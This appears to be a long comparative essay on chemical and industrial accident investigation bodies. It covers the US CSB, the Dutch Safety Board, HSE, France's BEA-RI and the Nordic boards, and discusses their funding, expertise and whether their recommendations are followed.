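Congress has refused every request to close the CSB. For fiscal year 2026 the House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. The final spending bill passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The bill was a large package, so the votes are weak evidence of how many members care about the CSB in particular.

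The Longview disaster happened while Congress was considering the budget for fiscal year 2027. When CSB investigators went to the mill, the agency's funding was guaranteed only until the end of September, and the investigation could easily take longer. The White House wanted to give the agency nothing after that, and the first House bill offered about $8 million. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat who represents Longview, happened to sit on the House Appropriations Committee. On June 3 the committee adopted her amendment adding more than $5 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident*, 2026). The amendment had support from both parties and brought the total back to $14 million.

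An agency's budget should not depend on whether the latest disaster happened in a particular member of Congress's district. But Congress had restored the money the year before without such a coincidence, so the amendment may only have settled the matter sooner.

In early December 2026 the CSB still has no full-year budget for fiscal 2027. Congress will probably pass another stopgap law when the current one expires on December 11, as Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The administration has reportedly suggested an extension to March 31, while some Democrats want one ending in February. If Congress passes nothing in time, federal agencies will have their third funding lapse of the year.

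Congress can keep paying the US Chemical Safety Board's staff, but only the president can nominate members to approve their reports, and the last two members' terms end in February. If he nominates no one, he could achieve much of what Congress has refused him.

The repeated threats have not silenced the board, as its letter to EPA shows, but they probably make it harder to recruit experienced engineers, who may be reluctant to join an agency that might not exist next year. Staff who are preparing for a possible closure also have less time to investigate accidents.

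### Three reports on Covid-19

The Dutch Safety Board also depends on the government for its money and its members. Its investigation of the Dutch response to Covid-19 was a good test of whether it would criticise the government.

The cabinet asked for the first investigation, which began in May 2020. Such a request can help ministers as well as the public, because ministers can answer awkward questions by saying that an inquiry is under way. The Board published three reports, according to the Institute for Government, although the request could have led to just one narrow report on the first few months.

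| Report | Published | Subject | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | February 2022 | The government's initial response | 21 months |
| Part 2 | October 2022 | Vaccination, masks, school closures and curfews | 18 months |
| Part 3 | October 2023 | The handling of public health risks from January 2020 to September 2022 | 19 months |

In its first report, the Board found that the country was not ready for a long national crisis, and that the government had concentrated on hospitals while the virus spread through nursing homes. Mark Rutte, who had led the government throughout the pandemic, was still prime minister when all three reports came out, the third about a month before a general election.

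Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the Board when it published the first report, had been finance minister in an earlier Rutte cabinet. The findings suggest he did not go easy on a former colleague, but appointing former politicians makes suspicion of favouritism hard to avoid.

There is no sign that the government punished the Board by cutting its budget or trying to close it. Political custom explains this more than law does. A Dutch cabinet usually has a majority in the lower house, so one that wanted to deprive the Board of funds might have less difficulty than President Trump has had in trying to close the CSB. American law gave the CSB stronger formal guarantees, but Congress kept the agency open through its control of spending.

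The Institute for Government thinks that leaving blame aside helped the Board finish several focused inquiries quickly. This approach also limited the Covid-19 reports, which could not hold ministers to account for their choices. The Dutch parliament has since started its own inquiry into the government's decision-making and the House of Representatives' role, which it expects to take three years.

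British ministers have more direct control over HSE. They appoint its board and can give it general directions, though not on enforcement in a particular case. They can also weaken it without interfering in any investigation, by cutting its budget. The 2010 spending review cut HSE's public funding by at least 35 per cent over four years. Abolishing HSE would be much harder than abolishing the CSB, because companies and workers would immediately notice the loss of a regulator that inspects plants every week.

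### A bureau inside a French ministry

France has tried a compromise between a regulator and a separate board. On September 26, 2019, a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant and a neighbouring warehouse in Rouen burned more than 9,000 tonnes of chemicals and sent a large black cloud over the city. Nobody died, but residents did not trust what officials told them about the smoke. In December 2020 the government created the Bureau d'enquêtes et d'analyses sur les risques industriels (BEA-RI), which investigates only industrial accidents.

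BEA-RI is part of the environment ministry, which also writes the rules for hazardous sites and oversees the inspectors who enforce them. To give it some distance, the government attached it to the ministry's general inspectorate instead of the directorate in charge of industrial risks. The minister appoints its director.

The bureau began under a ministerial order, and parliament later gave its safety investigations a basis in the Environmental Code. Investigators can enter sites and obtain documents, and they are supposed to take no instructions on their findings. If a criminal investigation runs at the same time, they need to cooperate with prosecutors over evidence the courts have seized.

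On paper this gives BEA-RI good protection from companies, reasonable protection from regulators and prosecutors, and little from the minister. A body inside a ministry can still write honest reports. Britain's air, marine and rail accident branches all belong to the transport ministry, and people generally regard them as independent. But they have had decades to earn that reputation, while BEA-RI has had about six years.

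The bureau has only a handful of investigators and appears to open around ten investigations a year. That would be more than the CSB opened in fiscal year 2025, though the French reports are usually shorter. Its cases include an explosion at a gunpowder factory in Bergerac in 2022 and a fire at a warehouse full of lithium batteries near Rouen in 2023.

BEA-RI's best-known report concerns a March 2021 fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg owned by the cloud company OVHcloud. It found that the building had no automatic extinguishing system and that firefighters had trouble getting the electricity cut off. The findings were useful to other data centres, but they embarrassed mainly the company. A harder test of BEA-RI's freedom to criticise government would be an accident at a plant that the ministry's inspectors had recently approved.

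## Does covering many sectors cost a board its expertise?

BEA-RI's investigators deal only with industrial accidents, while those at the Dutch Safety Board also deal with ferries, runways, level crossings and military exercises. When a mechanic dies beside an ammonia pipe, the Board may therefore have nobody who has worked in an ammonia plant. Its team would need someone to explain how a valve on such a pipe normally wears, and the people who know the valve best work for the company under investigation.

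### How often does each body see a chemical accident?

The Dutch Safety Board completed 156 investigations in 2025, but 139 of them were minor shipping and aviation incidents that it only summarised in a digest. The total therefore exaggerates how much busier the Board was than the CSB, which had four final reports. Three of the Board's investigations were industrial, about 2 per cent of the total and 18 per cent of the 17 fuller investigations.

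The higher figure is a better guide to how investigators spend their time, because a digest case takes very little work. Schelfhout and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2023 the yearly average ranged from 12 to 26 hours for a digest case, from 1,100 to 2,200 hours for a shorter investigation with its own report, and from roughly 4,000 to 19,000 hours for a large one. At those rates, all 139 digest cases together would have taken less time than one large investigation.

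Of the 530 occurrence reports the Dutch Safety Board received in 2025, 254 came from shipping, 247 from aviation and one from industry. Dutch factories obviously had more than one accident that year, and the Board can hear of them in other ways. Even so, an investigator who handled only chemical accidents in a country of 18 million people would have long idle periods.

| | Dutch Safety Board | CSB | HSE |
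|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 78.46 full-time posts filled out of 85 (2025) | 42 (September 2025) | Roughly 3,000 |
| People who investigate | About 44 (2023) | Some of the 42 | Roughly 1,000 inspectors, who also make routine visits |
| Yearly output | 17 fuller investigations, 3 of them industrial, and 139 digest cases | 4 final reports | Most deaths at work in Great Britain, usually without a full public report |
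| Laboratory | Hires outside ones | Hires outside ones | Has its own at Buxton |

The Dutch Safety Board finished almost as many industrial investigations as the CSB, although the United States has nearly 20 times as many people and the CSB investigates nothing else. This does not show that Dutch investigators are more productive, because the CSB's figure covers a fiscal year and only chemical releases, while a Dutch industrial case need not involve chemicals. One CSB investigation may also be much larger than another body's. Four reports was only a single year's output, and since 1998 the CSB has sent teams to roughly 180 incidents, or between six and seven a year.

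HSE's numbers are even harder to compare, because most of its cases involve a fall, a vehicle or a machine. In the year to March 2025, 124 workers died in accidents at work in Great Britain, few of them at chemical plants. The number of cases per HSE employee is therefore a poor measure of its expertise in chemical hazards such as ammonia.

Covering many sectors need not reduce a body's expertise. HSE regulates farms, building sites and refineries, yet it probably has more people who understand chemical plants than the CSB has employees. It can employ specialists in process safety, mechanical engineering and explosions because it is large and because they inspect plants when they are not investigating accidents.

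Maintaining expertise is harder for a small body with a broad remit. The Dutch Safety Board groups its investigators into four sectors (aviation, rail, shipping and industry) and lists 11 further fields in which it tries to keep up its knowledge, including food safety, defence and digital security. If it divided 44 investigators evenly among these 15 areas, each would get about three people. In practice some get fewer, because shipping and aviation need many more.

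### When the specialists are busy

In October 2022 a fast ferry and a water taxi collided in the Schuitengat, a channel near the Dutch island of Terschelling, killing four people. Although shipping made up 69 per cent of the Dutch Safety Board's investigations between 2019 and 2023, its shipping investigators had almost no time to spare, so it filled part of the team with people from other sectors. The investigation then more or less stopped for a while because team members had to give priority to other cases.

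Someone outside the Board who was involved in the case told Schelfhout and colleagues that the team had less maritime expertise than expected. This person trusted the findings but thought the recommendations were not concrete enough because the team had limited experience of shipping.

That is one person's opinion, but it plausibly explains where generalists struggle. A good investigator from any sector could find out why the supervisor at the fertiliser plant believed the pipe was empty, but it takes someone who knows such plants to decide which second valve to fit and whether it might create a new danger by trapping liquid ammonia.

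Staff turnover makes this worse, because one resignation can remove most of what a small organisation knows about a subject. Several specialists left the Board during the evaluation period, and it had no long-term staffing plan for replacing their knowledge. In 2023 it added eight permanent posts, partly to reduce its need to hire outside experts.

A very large case in one field can also take investigators away from all the others. The Dutch Safety Board's three Covid-19 investigations took 47,526 staff hours, about 35 per cent of the time its own staff spent on fuller investigations from 2020 to 2023. The government provided up to €9 million extra so that other work could continue, but the Board still started fewer investigations. It completed two or three large investigations a year from 2021 to 2023, compared with six to eight a year from 2014 to 2018.

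The CSB's narrow remit meant that nobody could have diverted it to a pandemic. This advantage is limited, since the Deepwater Horizon disaster drew the CSB away from its other cases in much the same way.

### Borrowing specialists

The Board's associate members are its most permanent source of outside knowledge. They help with investigations in their own fields and debate every draft. Those who served in 2025 included Huub Hulsker, a retired rear admiral; Jop Groeneweg, a professor who specialises in safety; and Colette Alma-Zeestraten, who used to run the Dutch chemical industry's trade association.

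For a single investigation, the Dutch Safety Board can add a supervisory committee, which it describes as made up of professionals in the field concerned. It can also hire a technical expert for a few weeks or pay a laboratory to test a part. After the crash of flight MH17, for example, the aerospace laboratory NLR studied the damage to the aircraft and the research institute TNO modelled the blast. Outside research, a category that also includes items such as animations and printing, made up 12 per cent of the Board's spending between 2019 and 2023.

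The CSB also depends on outside laboratories, because its staff of 42 could not run one. HSE has its own laboratory, which gives it more control over tests, but when HSE's own inspections are in question, the inspectors' colleagues test the evidence.

In the fertiliser plant investigation, the Dutch Safety Board might send the valve to a metallurgist and ask a professor of chemical engineering to join the committee. It would also want someone who had run an ammonia plant. The Netherlands has very few such plants, so a suitable person might work for a competitor, a supplier or the company's biggest customer.

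Such an expert may mislead the Board even if he is honest because, like a CSB investigator from the chemical industry, he may be too used to single valves to question them. But the CSB's investigators have left the industry, while a committee member may still work in it. If his employer also uses single valves, a recommendation to fit a second would cost the company money.

The Board has some protection against this, since committee members only advise. Its conflict-of-interest policy lets Board members withdraw from a case, and its reports name those who took part, so a reader can spot an obvious conflict, though few readers will know which companies do business with each other. A permanent investigator who knew enough about ammonia to argue with the expert would be better protection, so a board cannot safely rely on outsiders for all its expertise.

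### What a broad remit adds

Investigators on a multi-sector board can stay in practice during years with few industrial accidents by working on cases in other sectors. Much of the job is the same whatever has gone wrong, such as interviewing a frightened witness or working out which warnings reached a manager. The Dutch Safety Board deliberately puts people from one sector on cases in another so that they learn from each other.

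Methods developed for one sector can also be used in others. One of the Board's standard tools, Tripod, grew out of research that universities in Leiden and Manchester did for Shell. It helps investigators identify which barriers failed in an accident and trace those failures to the working conditions behind them. The Board has since used it well outside the oil industry, including on software.

The Covid-19 investigation produced a new technique, in which investigators telephoned several key people every week during the crisis and recorded what each of them believed at that moment. Witnesses usually describe decisions months later, when they have forgotten details and know the outcome. Weekly calls could also work in any other slow emergency, such as a long chemical leak.

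Some problems span several sectors. In 2025 the Dutch Safety Board published an investigation into the safety of migrant workers, who may work for an agency and move from a slaughterhouse to a warehouse within weeks. A chemical board would notice them only if a chemical release injured them, and would probably treat their language or housing as background to that accident. The Dutch board's chairman, Chris van Dam, drew a broader lesson in the annual report, writing that a company could outsource all its safety risks and do very well in an audit, but that this would be pointless without staff who cared about safety.

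After asking the public for ideas, the Dutch Safety Board began to focus on ecological safety, digital security and social safety as well, according to the Institute for Government. Outsiders told Schelfhout and colleagues that the Board owed its reputation to its work on physical safety and might damage that reputation by judging subjects it knew less well. Other institutions already studied many of these subjects. Staff also had doubts, and people within the Board had earlier disagreed over whether to investigate sexual misconduct at the television talent show *The Voice of Holland*.

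The Board's methods may not suit the new themes either. One interviewee said that investigators naturally looked for a chain of causes and then for measures to break it, which suits a burst reactor better than workplace bullying. The evaluators urged the Board to choose narrower topics within the new themes and to recruit people who understood them. That seems right, because a broad remit doesn't give the Board expertise in every subject it may investigate.

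### Finland and Sweden

Sweden, another small country, also combines sectors. Its accident investigation authority began with aviation in 1978 and took on other serious accidents from 1990. It has since investigated a 1998 fire at a Gothenburg discotheque, which killed 63 people, and a fatal roller coaster accident at Stockholm's Gröna Lund amusement park in 2023. No country could justify a permanent board for roller coasters alone, so without a multi-sector board, the regulator or a temporary commission would have had to investigate.

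Finland's Safety Investigation Authority goes further in using outside experts. It has a small permanent staff and trains specialists in accident investigation before it needs them. After an accident, it builds a team around an experienced investigator and people who know the field. This solves part of the problem the Dutch Safety Board had at the Schuitengat, because the experts already know the investigation method. It does not remove conflicts of interest, because most of the experts still have other employers.

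The Finnish government can also ask the authority to investigate exceptional events that are not accidents in the ordinary sense. It did so after a 2024 data breach at the City of Helsinki's education division, in which an intruder got in through a remote-access server the city had not updated.

These examples show that the model can work in more than one country, but not that it makes people safer than separate boards would. Academic research has not settled this. Alexander Cedergren and Kurt Petersen's 2011 comparison of national accident investigation boards examined how they investigated and what kinds of causes they reported, not how many accidents they prevented.

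### Cars that drive for part of the journey

Software is a good test of a generalist board because it changes quickly and most experts work for companies that make or sell it. The Dutch Safety Board's first large test was a two-year investigation of driver assistance systems, which can steer, brake or keep a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The board published its report on November 28, 2019.

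About half of new cars already had driver-assistance systems, according to NL Times' *Gov't, car industry too focused on self-driving cars, not enough on safety* (2019). The Board concluded that governments and manufacturers were so interested in the fully self-driving cars of the future that they paid little attention to the risks of existing systems. Manufacturers often put these systems on the road before they were fully developed and kept changing them afterwards, and drivers did not always know what their cars could do.

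The investigators combined accident studies with published research and discussions with experts (Connected Automated Driving, *Who's in control?*, 2021). Their most useful findings concerned the driver. In *Who is in control?*, a presentation for the Board, Berends (2020) explained that people who let a car do part of the driving become less alert and take longer to react when they have to take over. She called for designs that prevent operating errors and make it clear whether the person or the car is in control. She also criticised advertising and instructions that left buyers with a poor understanding of the systems' limits.

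The Board had already met this problem in aviation. In the Turkish Airlines crash near Schiphol in 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to reduce engine power, and the pilots noticed too late. The danger is greater on the road because drivers lack a pilot's training. The Board's years of investigating aviation accidents left it well placed to recognise this.

The Dutch Safety Board asked the Dutch infrastructure minister to put human factors and responsible innovation on the agenda of the United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules. Specialists had not necessarily given these subjects enough attention. Most of the forum's work had traditionally concentrated on technical engineering, according to a later letter published by the European Transport Safety Council. Distance from car engineering probably helped the Board's generalists in this case.

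### A security flaw in Citrix software

The second test required more technical knowledge. The American company Citrix makes software that lets employees log in to their employer's systems remotely. On December 17, 2019, it announced a flaw that could let attackers take over a server running some of its products. It had no permanent fix yet, so it published temporary protective measures, which attackers could use to work out how to exploit the flaw.

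About 80 per cent of Dutch central government organisations and two-thirds of municipalities and provinces used the software. Citrix and a group of volunteer security researchers told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about Dutch organisations that were still vulnerable, and expected it to warn them. The NCSC warned only central government and operators of vital services, because it believed it had no legal mandate to warn anyone else. More than 500 servers were still fairly easy to enter when the attacks began in January 2020. In July, intruders still had access to at least 25.

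The Dutch Safety Board investigated this and several similar cases. Its full report, *Kwetsbaar door software* (2021, in Dutch), is unusually frank about how the team learned the subject. The team started with a two-day training course from a security company, then analysed about 1,200 documents and held more than 40 interviews. A technical specialist worked alongside the project leader and four investigators.

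Two days of training would not have taught the investigators to find a flaw in Citrix's code, so they relied on methods they already knew. They used one, Tripod, to analyse the incident and another, CAST, to map who was responsible for controlling each risk, from the software maker to the government. They also compared software with food and transport, where the state takes more responsibility for product safety and for warning the public.

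This worked well for the failed warnings. An investigator needs little knowledge of code to ask why an agency with a list of likely victims did not phone them, and would ask the same question about contaminated food. The finding was also awkward for the justice ministry, which funds the Board, because the NCSC was part of that ministry.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* also criticised software manufacturers for sending customers a constant stream of updates without correcting the deeper weaknesses in their products. Customers often lack the expertise or bargaining power to demand better. The Board recommended European quality requirements for software and a central government system for warning every potential victim directly.

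However, the Board lacked contacts in the industry. During the research phase, its team tried to reach three other manufacturers whose products it was examining, Fortinet, F5 and Palo Alto, by email, by post and through their websites, but none responded. The team considered approaching the companies' security response teams but decided against it because those teams handled current emergencies. Fortinet and F5 later commented on the draft, but the Board never managed to reach Palo Alto. A body that dealt with these companies every month would probably have known whom to contact.

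### Who advised on Citrix?

A supervisory committee met four times during the Citrix investigation. A Board member chaired it, and its members included Pieter Bindt, an associate Board member who had once run the Dutch military intelligence service. Members from outside the Board included Michel van Eeten, a professor of cybersecurity governance; Marietje Schaake, a policy specialist at Stanford University; Inge Bryan, who ran the security company Fox-IT; and Martijn Dekker, who headed information security at the bank ABN AMRO.

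These people knew the subject well, but some had an interest in the outcome. Fox-IT sells security services, so it could gain if Dutch organisations took the danger more seriously. ABN AMRO buys software, and the Board recommended that buyers join forces to demand safer products, as several Dutch banks already did. Bindt's former service had supplied intelligence and security advice that led ministers to urge organisations to switch off their Citrix servers, though he had left the service years before.

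No committee member worked mainly for a software manufacturer, though Dekker also sat on a security board at IBM, so the committee's experience was mostly in buying, defending or studying software. This may have made it easier to criticise manufacturers but harder to judge what a better product would cost to build. The industry group BSA (2022) wrote that it supported the Board's overall aim, and noted that it could respond only after the draft was complete.

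There is no sign that anyone on the committee distorted the findings. The members served in a personal capacity, and the report lists their main jobs and the team members' names, so readers can check for conflicts of interest themselves. If the Board had insisted on experts with no connection to the software business, it would have had very few to choose from.

### Has the Board investigated AI since?

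The Dutch Safety Board made digital security a priority in September 2023 and intended to start an investigation in each of its new areas within a year. By mid-2024 it had opened two investigations on social safety and was planning one on flooding, but had none on digital security. The two researchers it recruited later that year were to work on social and ecological safety. Its annual report for 2025 lists no finished or ongoing investigation of an AI system.

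The justice ministry's inspectorate did examine the algorithms that the Dutch probation service used to estimate how likely offenders were to reoffend. In February 2026 it concluded that errors had made the estimate too high or too low in about a quarter of cases, according to written questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026). MPs asked whether the errors had led to wrong decisions and whether the government would investigate the consequences.

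## Whose recommendations are acted on?

After the death at the fertiliser plant, all three bodies would probably want the company to fit a second valve on its ammonia pipe, and other plants to do the same. The CSB would have to persuade the company and the other plants. The Dutch Safety Board could make the company reply, and a minister would then have to decide whether the reply was good enough. HSE could order the company to do the work if existing law supported the order.

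### Asking, answering and ordering

The CSB would send separate recommendations to the company, the standards committee and OSHA. Its staff track each recommendation until it closes, the board members vote on every change of status, and the agency publishes the result. The company does not have to answer, but the board can grade the response unacceptable if the company disagrees or stays silent for 270 days, according to the CSB's explanation of its grades. The board leaves the recommendation open if it thinks more persuasion might work, and closes it if not.

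Federal regulators have a firmer duty to answer. The CSB's statute gives the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, 180 days to reply in writing. EPA must give its reasons if it rejects a recommendation or carries out only part of it, but neither EPA nor the Secretary has to agree with the CSB.

Public criticism sometimes prompts a company to act. In August 2025 the CSB criticised Didion Milling for failing to act on nine recommendations made after a 2017 explosion at its corn mill in Wisconsin. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*, reported that by early September the company had told the CSB that it had either carried them out or intended to do so.

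Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, had a fatal explosion in 2021, has been less responsive. It did not answer the Chemical Safety Board's letters, including one that arrived after it had pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

A Dutch company that receives a recommendation from the Dutch Safety Board must reply or risk a fine. It sends its reply to the relevant minister, who has a year to decide whether further measures are necessary and must tell both the company and the Board. Ministers who receive recommendations reply directly to the Board. For each investigation report, the Board then publishes a memorandum on the replies. The public can see how recipients responded, but a reply does not guarantee action. Recipients are responsible for carrying out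 the recommendations, and the minister may decide that nothing more is necessary.

HSE has less need to make recommendations to a company it has investigated, because an inspector can issue an improvement notice. But a notice covers only one company and must be based on a breach of existing law. To change practice across an industry, HSE needs guidance that companies accept and inspectors can enforce, and it tried to produce such guidance after Buncefield.

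### What happened to 16 Dutch recommendations

In its annual report for 2025, the Dutch Safety Board highlighted the replies to five investigations, which had produced 16 recommendations. It judged that recipients had followed three, partly followed eight, and not followed or not yet followed five.

| Investigation | Followed | Partly followed | Not followed or not yet followed |
|---|---|---|---|
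| Water taxi collision in Rotterdam | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rail accident at Voorschoten | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Near mid-air collision at Rotterdam | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shipping safety in the North Sea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Landing short of the runway at Schiphol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The Board chose these five cases itself and did not explain how, so they may be better or worse than usual. Even if "partly followed" counts as followed, recipients followed only 69 per cent of the recommendations in these cases, while Berenschot found a figure of 85 per cent for investigations from 2018 to 2022. The standard of proof probably explains some of the gap, since Berenschot accepted what organisations said, while the Board looked for specific commitments and signs of real improvement.

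The Voorschoten case had the most refusals. In April 2023 a freight train and then a passenger train hit a crane working on the railway there, killing the crane operator. The Board asked ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, to put robust barriers around worksites where trains keep running. It also asked ProRail to stop using "island possessions", in which a crew works on a closed track between open ones, and to stop giving crews short periods to cross an open track.

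ProRail did not commit to ending either practice, and its reply did not specifically address barriers around the whole worksite. The Board recorded the recommendation as not followed.

ProRail may have had a practical reason for this. Closing more tracks at once means cancelling more trains, and the government expects ProRail to keep the network available. The Board had foreseen the problem and asked the State Secretary for Infrastructure to give safe working a proper place in what the government commissions ProRail to do. He replied that he was continuing to urge various parties to focus on safety. The Board recorded that this recommendation was not followed either.

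The case shows a weakness in the Dutch procedure. The minister's decision is meant to correct a company's inadequate response, but the ministry responsible for ProRail had itself failed to follow a recommendation from the same report.

Recipients are sometimes right to refuse a recommendation. After an Airbus touched down before the start of Runway 22 at Schiphol, the Board asked the airport to restrict landings there by similar aircraft until it had made adjustments. The airport's risk analysis suggested that a restriction might create greater risks, so the airport instead moved the lights and markings that guide pilots as they land. The Board graded this response as only partly adequate, but if the analysis was sound, passengers are safer than they would have been under the restriction.

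### What the CSB counts as closed

The CSB's figures look much better than the Dutch ones. According to its online counter, the CSB had issued 1,061 recommendations by November 2026, of which 932 (88 per cent) were closed and 129 were open. The closure rate was the same at the end of September 2025.

The CSB calls a recommendation closed once it has stopped pursuing it. The recipient may have done what the board asked, done something else that worked as well, or done more. But the board also closes a recommendation when it gives up on persuading the recipient, when the plant has shut, or when it accepts that the recommendation was mistaken or out of date. After a 2020 fire at a North Carolina paper mill, for example, it made three recommendations to Evergreen Packaging. Its public list shows them as 100 per cent closed, but the board closed all three because they no longer applied.

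CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) misleadingly describes all 902 recommendations closed by then as "successfully closed". CSB's older *Recommendations Statistics* is more informative because it breaks closures down by outcome. By January 2017, the agency had closed 599 of the 788 recommendations it had issued. Recipients had acted acceptably on 523, about two-thirds of all those issued. Of the other closed recommendations, 44 no longer applied, the board had reconsidered or replaced nine, and recipients had refused or ignored 23.

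The share of CSB recommendations that recipients did not implement was higher among more recent closures. The board's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) covers the 156 recommendations it closed from October 2014 to September 2019. Recipients had not implemented 45 of them, or 29 per cent.

The same report describes the CSB's attempt to find out whether changes last. Federal paperwork rules limited the agency to nine questionnaires, covering 22 recommendations. Eight recipients answered and Chevron declined. Of the 18 recommendations covered by the replies, 15 were still in effect. One of the other three had lapsed because the plant had closed.

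The CSB concluded that its recommendations generally remain in effect, but this survey doesn't support so broad a conclusion. CSB staff chose recommendations that were important and hard to check from outside, and the companies reported on themselves. Checking again years later is still a good idea, because a company may drop a new procedure once the managers who remember the accident have left. A Dutch memorandum, which records how recipients respond to a report, may miss this.

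The closure rate also gives the agency an incentive to close recommendations. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* quotes the agency's director of recommendations, Chuck Barbee, as saying that closing more recommendations than it issues is welcome "because our numbers get better". He added that each closure is a chance to fill a gap in safety, which is true when the recipient has carried out the recommendation.

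### The shut-off valves

The CSB's recommendations on shut-off valves are a good test of its ability to persuade, because it made similar requests to an industry body and two regulators on the same day. When a pipe or tank ruptures and the fuel catches fire, someone has to close a valve to stop the flow. If the valve has only a handwheel, that person may have to walk into the fire to turn it. Staff can close a remotely operated valve from a safe place, or it can close automatically.

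Three American sites lacked adequate remote isolation valves in 2019. At a storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas, a fire began at a tank that nobody could isolate remotely and spread to 14 more. It burned for three days and caused over $150 million in property damage, according to The Chemical Engineer's *US industry risking lives due to lack of remote isolation equipment*. A Philadelphia refinery never reopened after its fire and explosions. At the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, fires burned for more than a month.

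The CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (July 2024) examines these and other accidents. Guidance on remote isolation valves had existed for many years, but companies had not consistently followed it, so the agency wanted requirements. It asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association and standards body, to specify when companies must install the valves, using the word "shall" instead of "should". It asked EPA and OSHA only to change their rules so that companies would have to evaluate whether they needed the valves.

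In May 2026, API published a revised standard that changed "should" to "shall" in several clauses and added requirements for storage vessels that hold flammable liquids. *Board Action Report*, by the CSB's general counsel (Messer, 2026), records that the agency's two members voted on July 9 and 10 to close the recommendation as acceptably carried out.

This was a success for persuasion, and it took less than two years. But the document is still a "recommended practice", which binds a company only if the company adopts it or a regulator enforces it. The CSB had wanted rules that would also apply to chemical plants and storage terminals. The document's title refers to refinery valves, but the board was satisfied that the new requirements were broad enough.

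Neither the EPA nor OSHA has made the change the CSB asked for. The CSB's *Status Change Summary EPA (Remote Isolation R2)* (2024) and *Status Change Summary OSHA (Remote Isolation R3)* (2024) give both recommendations their initial status, "Open – Awaiting Response or Evaluation/Approval of Response". Both were still open in late November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

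That status can mean that a regulator has not replied, that CSB staff are studying its reply, or that the board has yet to vote. Outsiders cannot tell which from the label. If the regulator has not replied in more than two years, the CSB could have graded the response unacceptable long ago under its own 270-day rule. In February 2026, EPA proposed cutting back the rule that the CSB wanted it to extend.

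On November 12, 2026 the CSB released a video about the three accidents that urged companies to install the valves.

### When a regulator does not act

In September 2002 the CSB asked OSHA to regulate reactive chemicals more fully. OSHA had 180 days to respond but had still not done so by early April 2003, and it was unlikely to face a penalty, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003).

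In July 2013 the CSB held a public meeting about seven recommendations that OSHA had not acted on. They arose from accidents between 2001 and 2010 (The Pump Handle, *US Chemical Safety Board to hit hard on OSHA's inaction*, 2013). The board considered rating OSHA's response unacceptable, a rating it rarely gave another federal agency.

OSHA's director of enforcement programmes gave the regulator's side in *Statement of Thomas Galassi* (2013). OSHA and its state partners regulated more than 8 million workplaces, and more than 4,500 workers died on the job each year. A regulator with those responsibilities may reasonably put another hazard ahead of the one the CSB has just investigated. New rules also take years of consultation and can end up in court. These are reasons to refuse a recommendation or set a timetable for acting on it, but not to leave it open for a decade.

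One of the CSB's longest disputes with OSHA concerned storage tanks. In July 2001 an acid tank exploded at a refinery in Delaware City, killing a worker. The CSB asked OSHA to extend its main process safety rule to unpressurised tanks connected to equipment the rule already covered. More than ten years later, OSHA had not done so, according to ISHN's *CSB chemical safety facility improvement is in slow mo*.

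By then the tank at Caribbean Petroleum, which was exempt from the same rule, had overflowed and exploded. The tanks that burned at Deer Park in 2019 were unpressurised too. The change the CSB wanted after Delaware City might not have covered either site, because it was limited to tanks connected to other regulated equipment. But if OSHA had reviewed the exemption in 2002, it might also have asked whether the exemption made sense for fuel depots.

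### How Britain carried out the Buncefield recommendations

British regulators set up a task group with the fuel industry without waiting for the Buncefield board's recommendations. The group published its first proposals in October 2006, ten months after the explosion. They covered petrol tanks at major hazard sites if the tanks had walls higher than five metres and were filled at more than 100 cubic metres an hour.

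The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board published its 25 recommendations on depots the following March, in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007). Some repeated the task group's proposals. The most important, which the task group had stopped short of making, was that every depot should have an automatic system to stop tanks from overflowing, independent of the ordinary gauge. The board also wanted the depot receiving the fuel to have the final say over stopping the flow, which supervisors at Buncefield had lacked for two of their three pipelines.

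The board expected the regulators, known as the Competent Authority, to treat its recommendations as the minimum that existing law required, so that inspectors could enforce them. It also asked the authority to start reviewing every similar depot immediately and to agree a plan with dates for each one, so that inspectors could hold the depot to it. New depots could install the equipment more easily than old ones, and the board accepted that the work had to be done in stages to avoid disrupting fuel supplies.

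The board thought a temporary task group was not enough, because someone would have to keep raising standards after the publicity faded. The regulators, industry and trade unions formed the Process Safety Leadership Group, which built on the task group's work. The leadership group's final report gave guidance on all 25 recommendations, according to HSE's account of its response to Buncefield. Depot operators could now use the guidance to look up what the regulator expected, and inspectors could check depots against it.

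The best argument for involving a regulator is that the people who would enforce the guidance helped to write it, and the companies that would pay for the equipment took part in the discussions. The CSB got new industry guidance when API revised its valve standard, but no American regulator has yet followed with a rule.

The British process was less open about results. HSE's account lists guidance, research and a ten-year review, but omits how many depots fitted automatic systems and when. HSE also has no equivalent of the CSB's public list, where anyone can check the status of a recommendation. The share of Buncefield recommendations carried out in Britain may well be higher than is usual for the CSB's or the Dutch Safety Board's recommendations, but there is no comparable figure to confirm it.

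### Would a regulator recommend changing its own rules?

The Buncefield recommendations were mostly addressed to companies. The board did not ask for changes to the law because it assumed existing law was strong enough. If that turned out to be wrong, the Health and Safety Commission and the environment ministry were to propose changes.

This was a reasonable assumption, given how broad British employers' general duty is. But the board noticed one gap in the COMAH regulations, which did not cover petrol pipelines, and said it might return to the subject.

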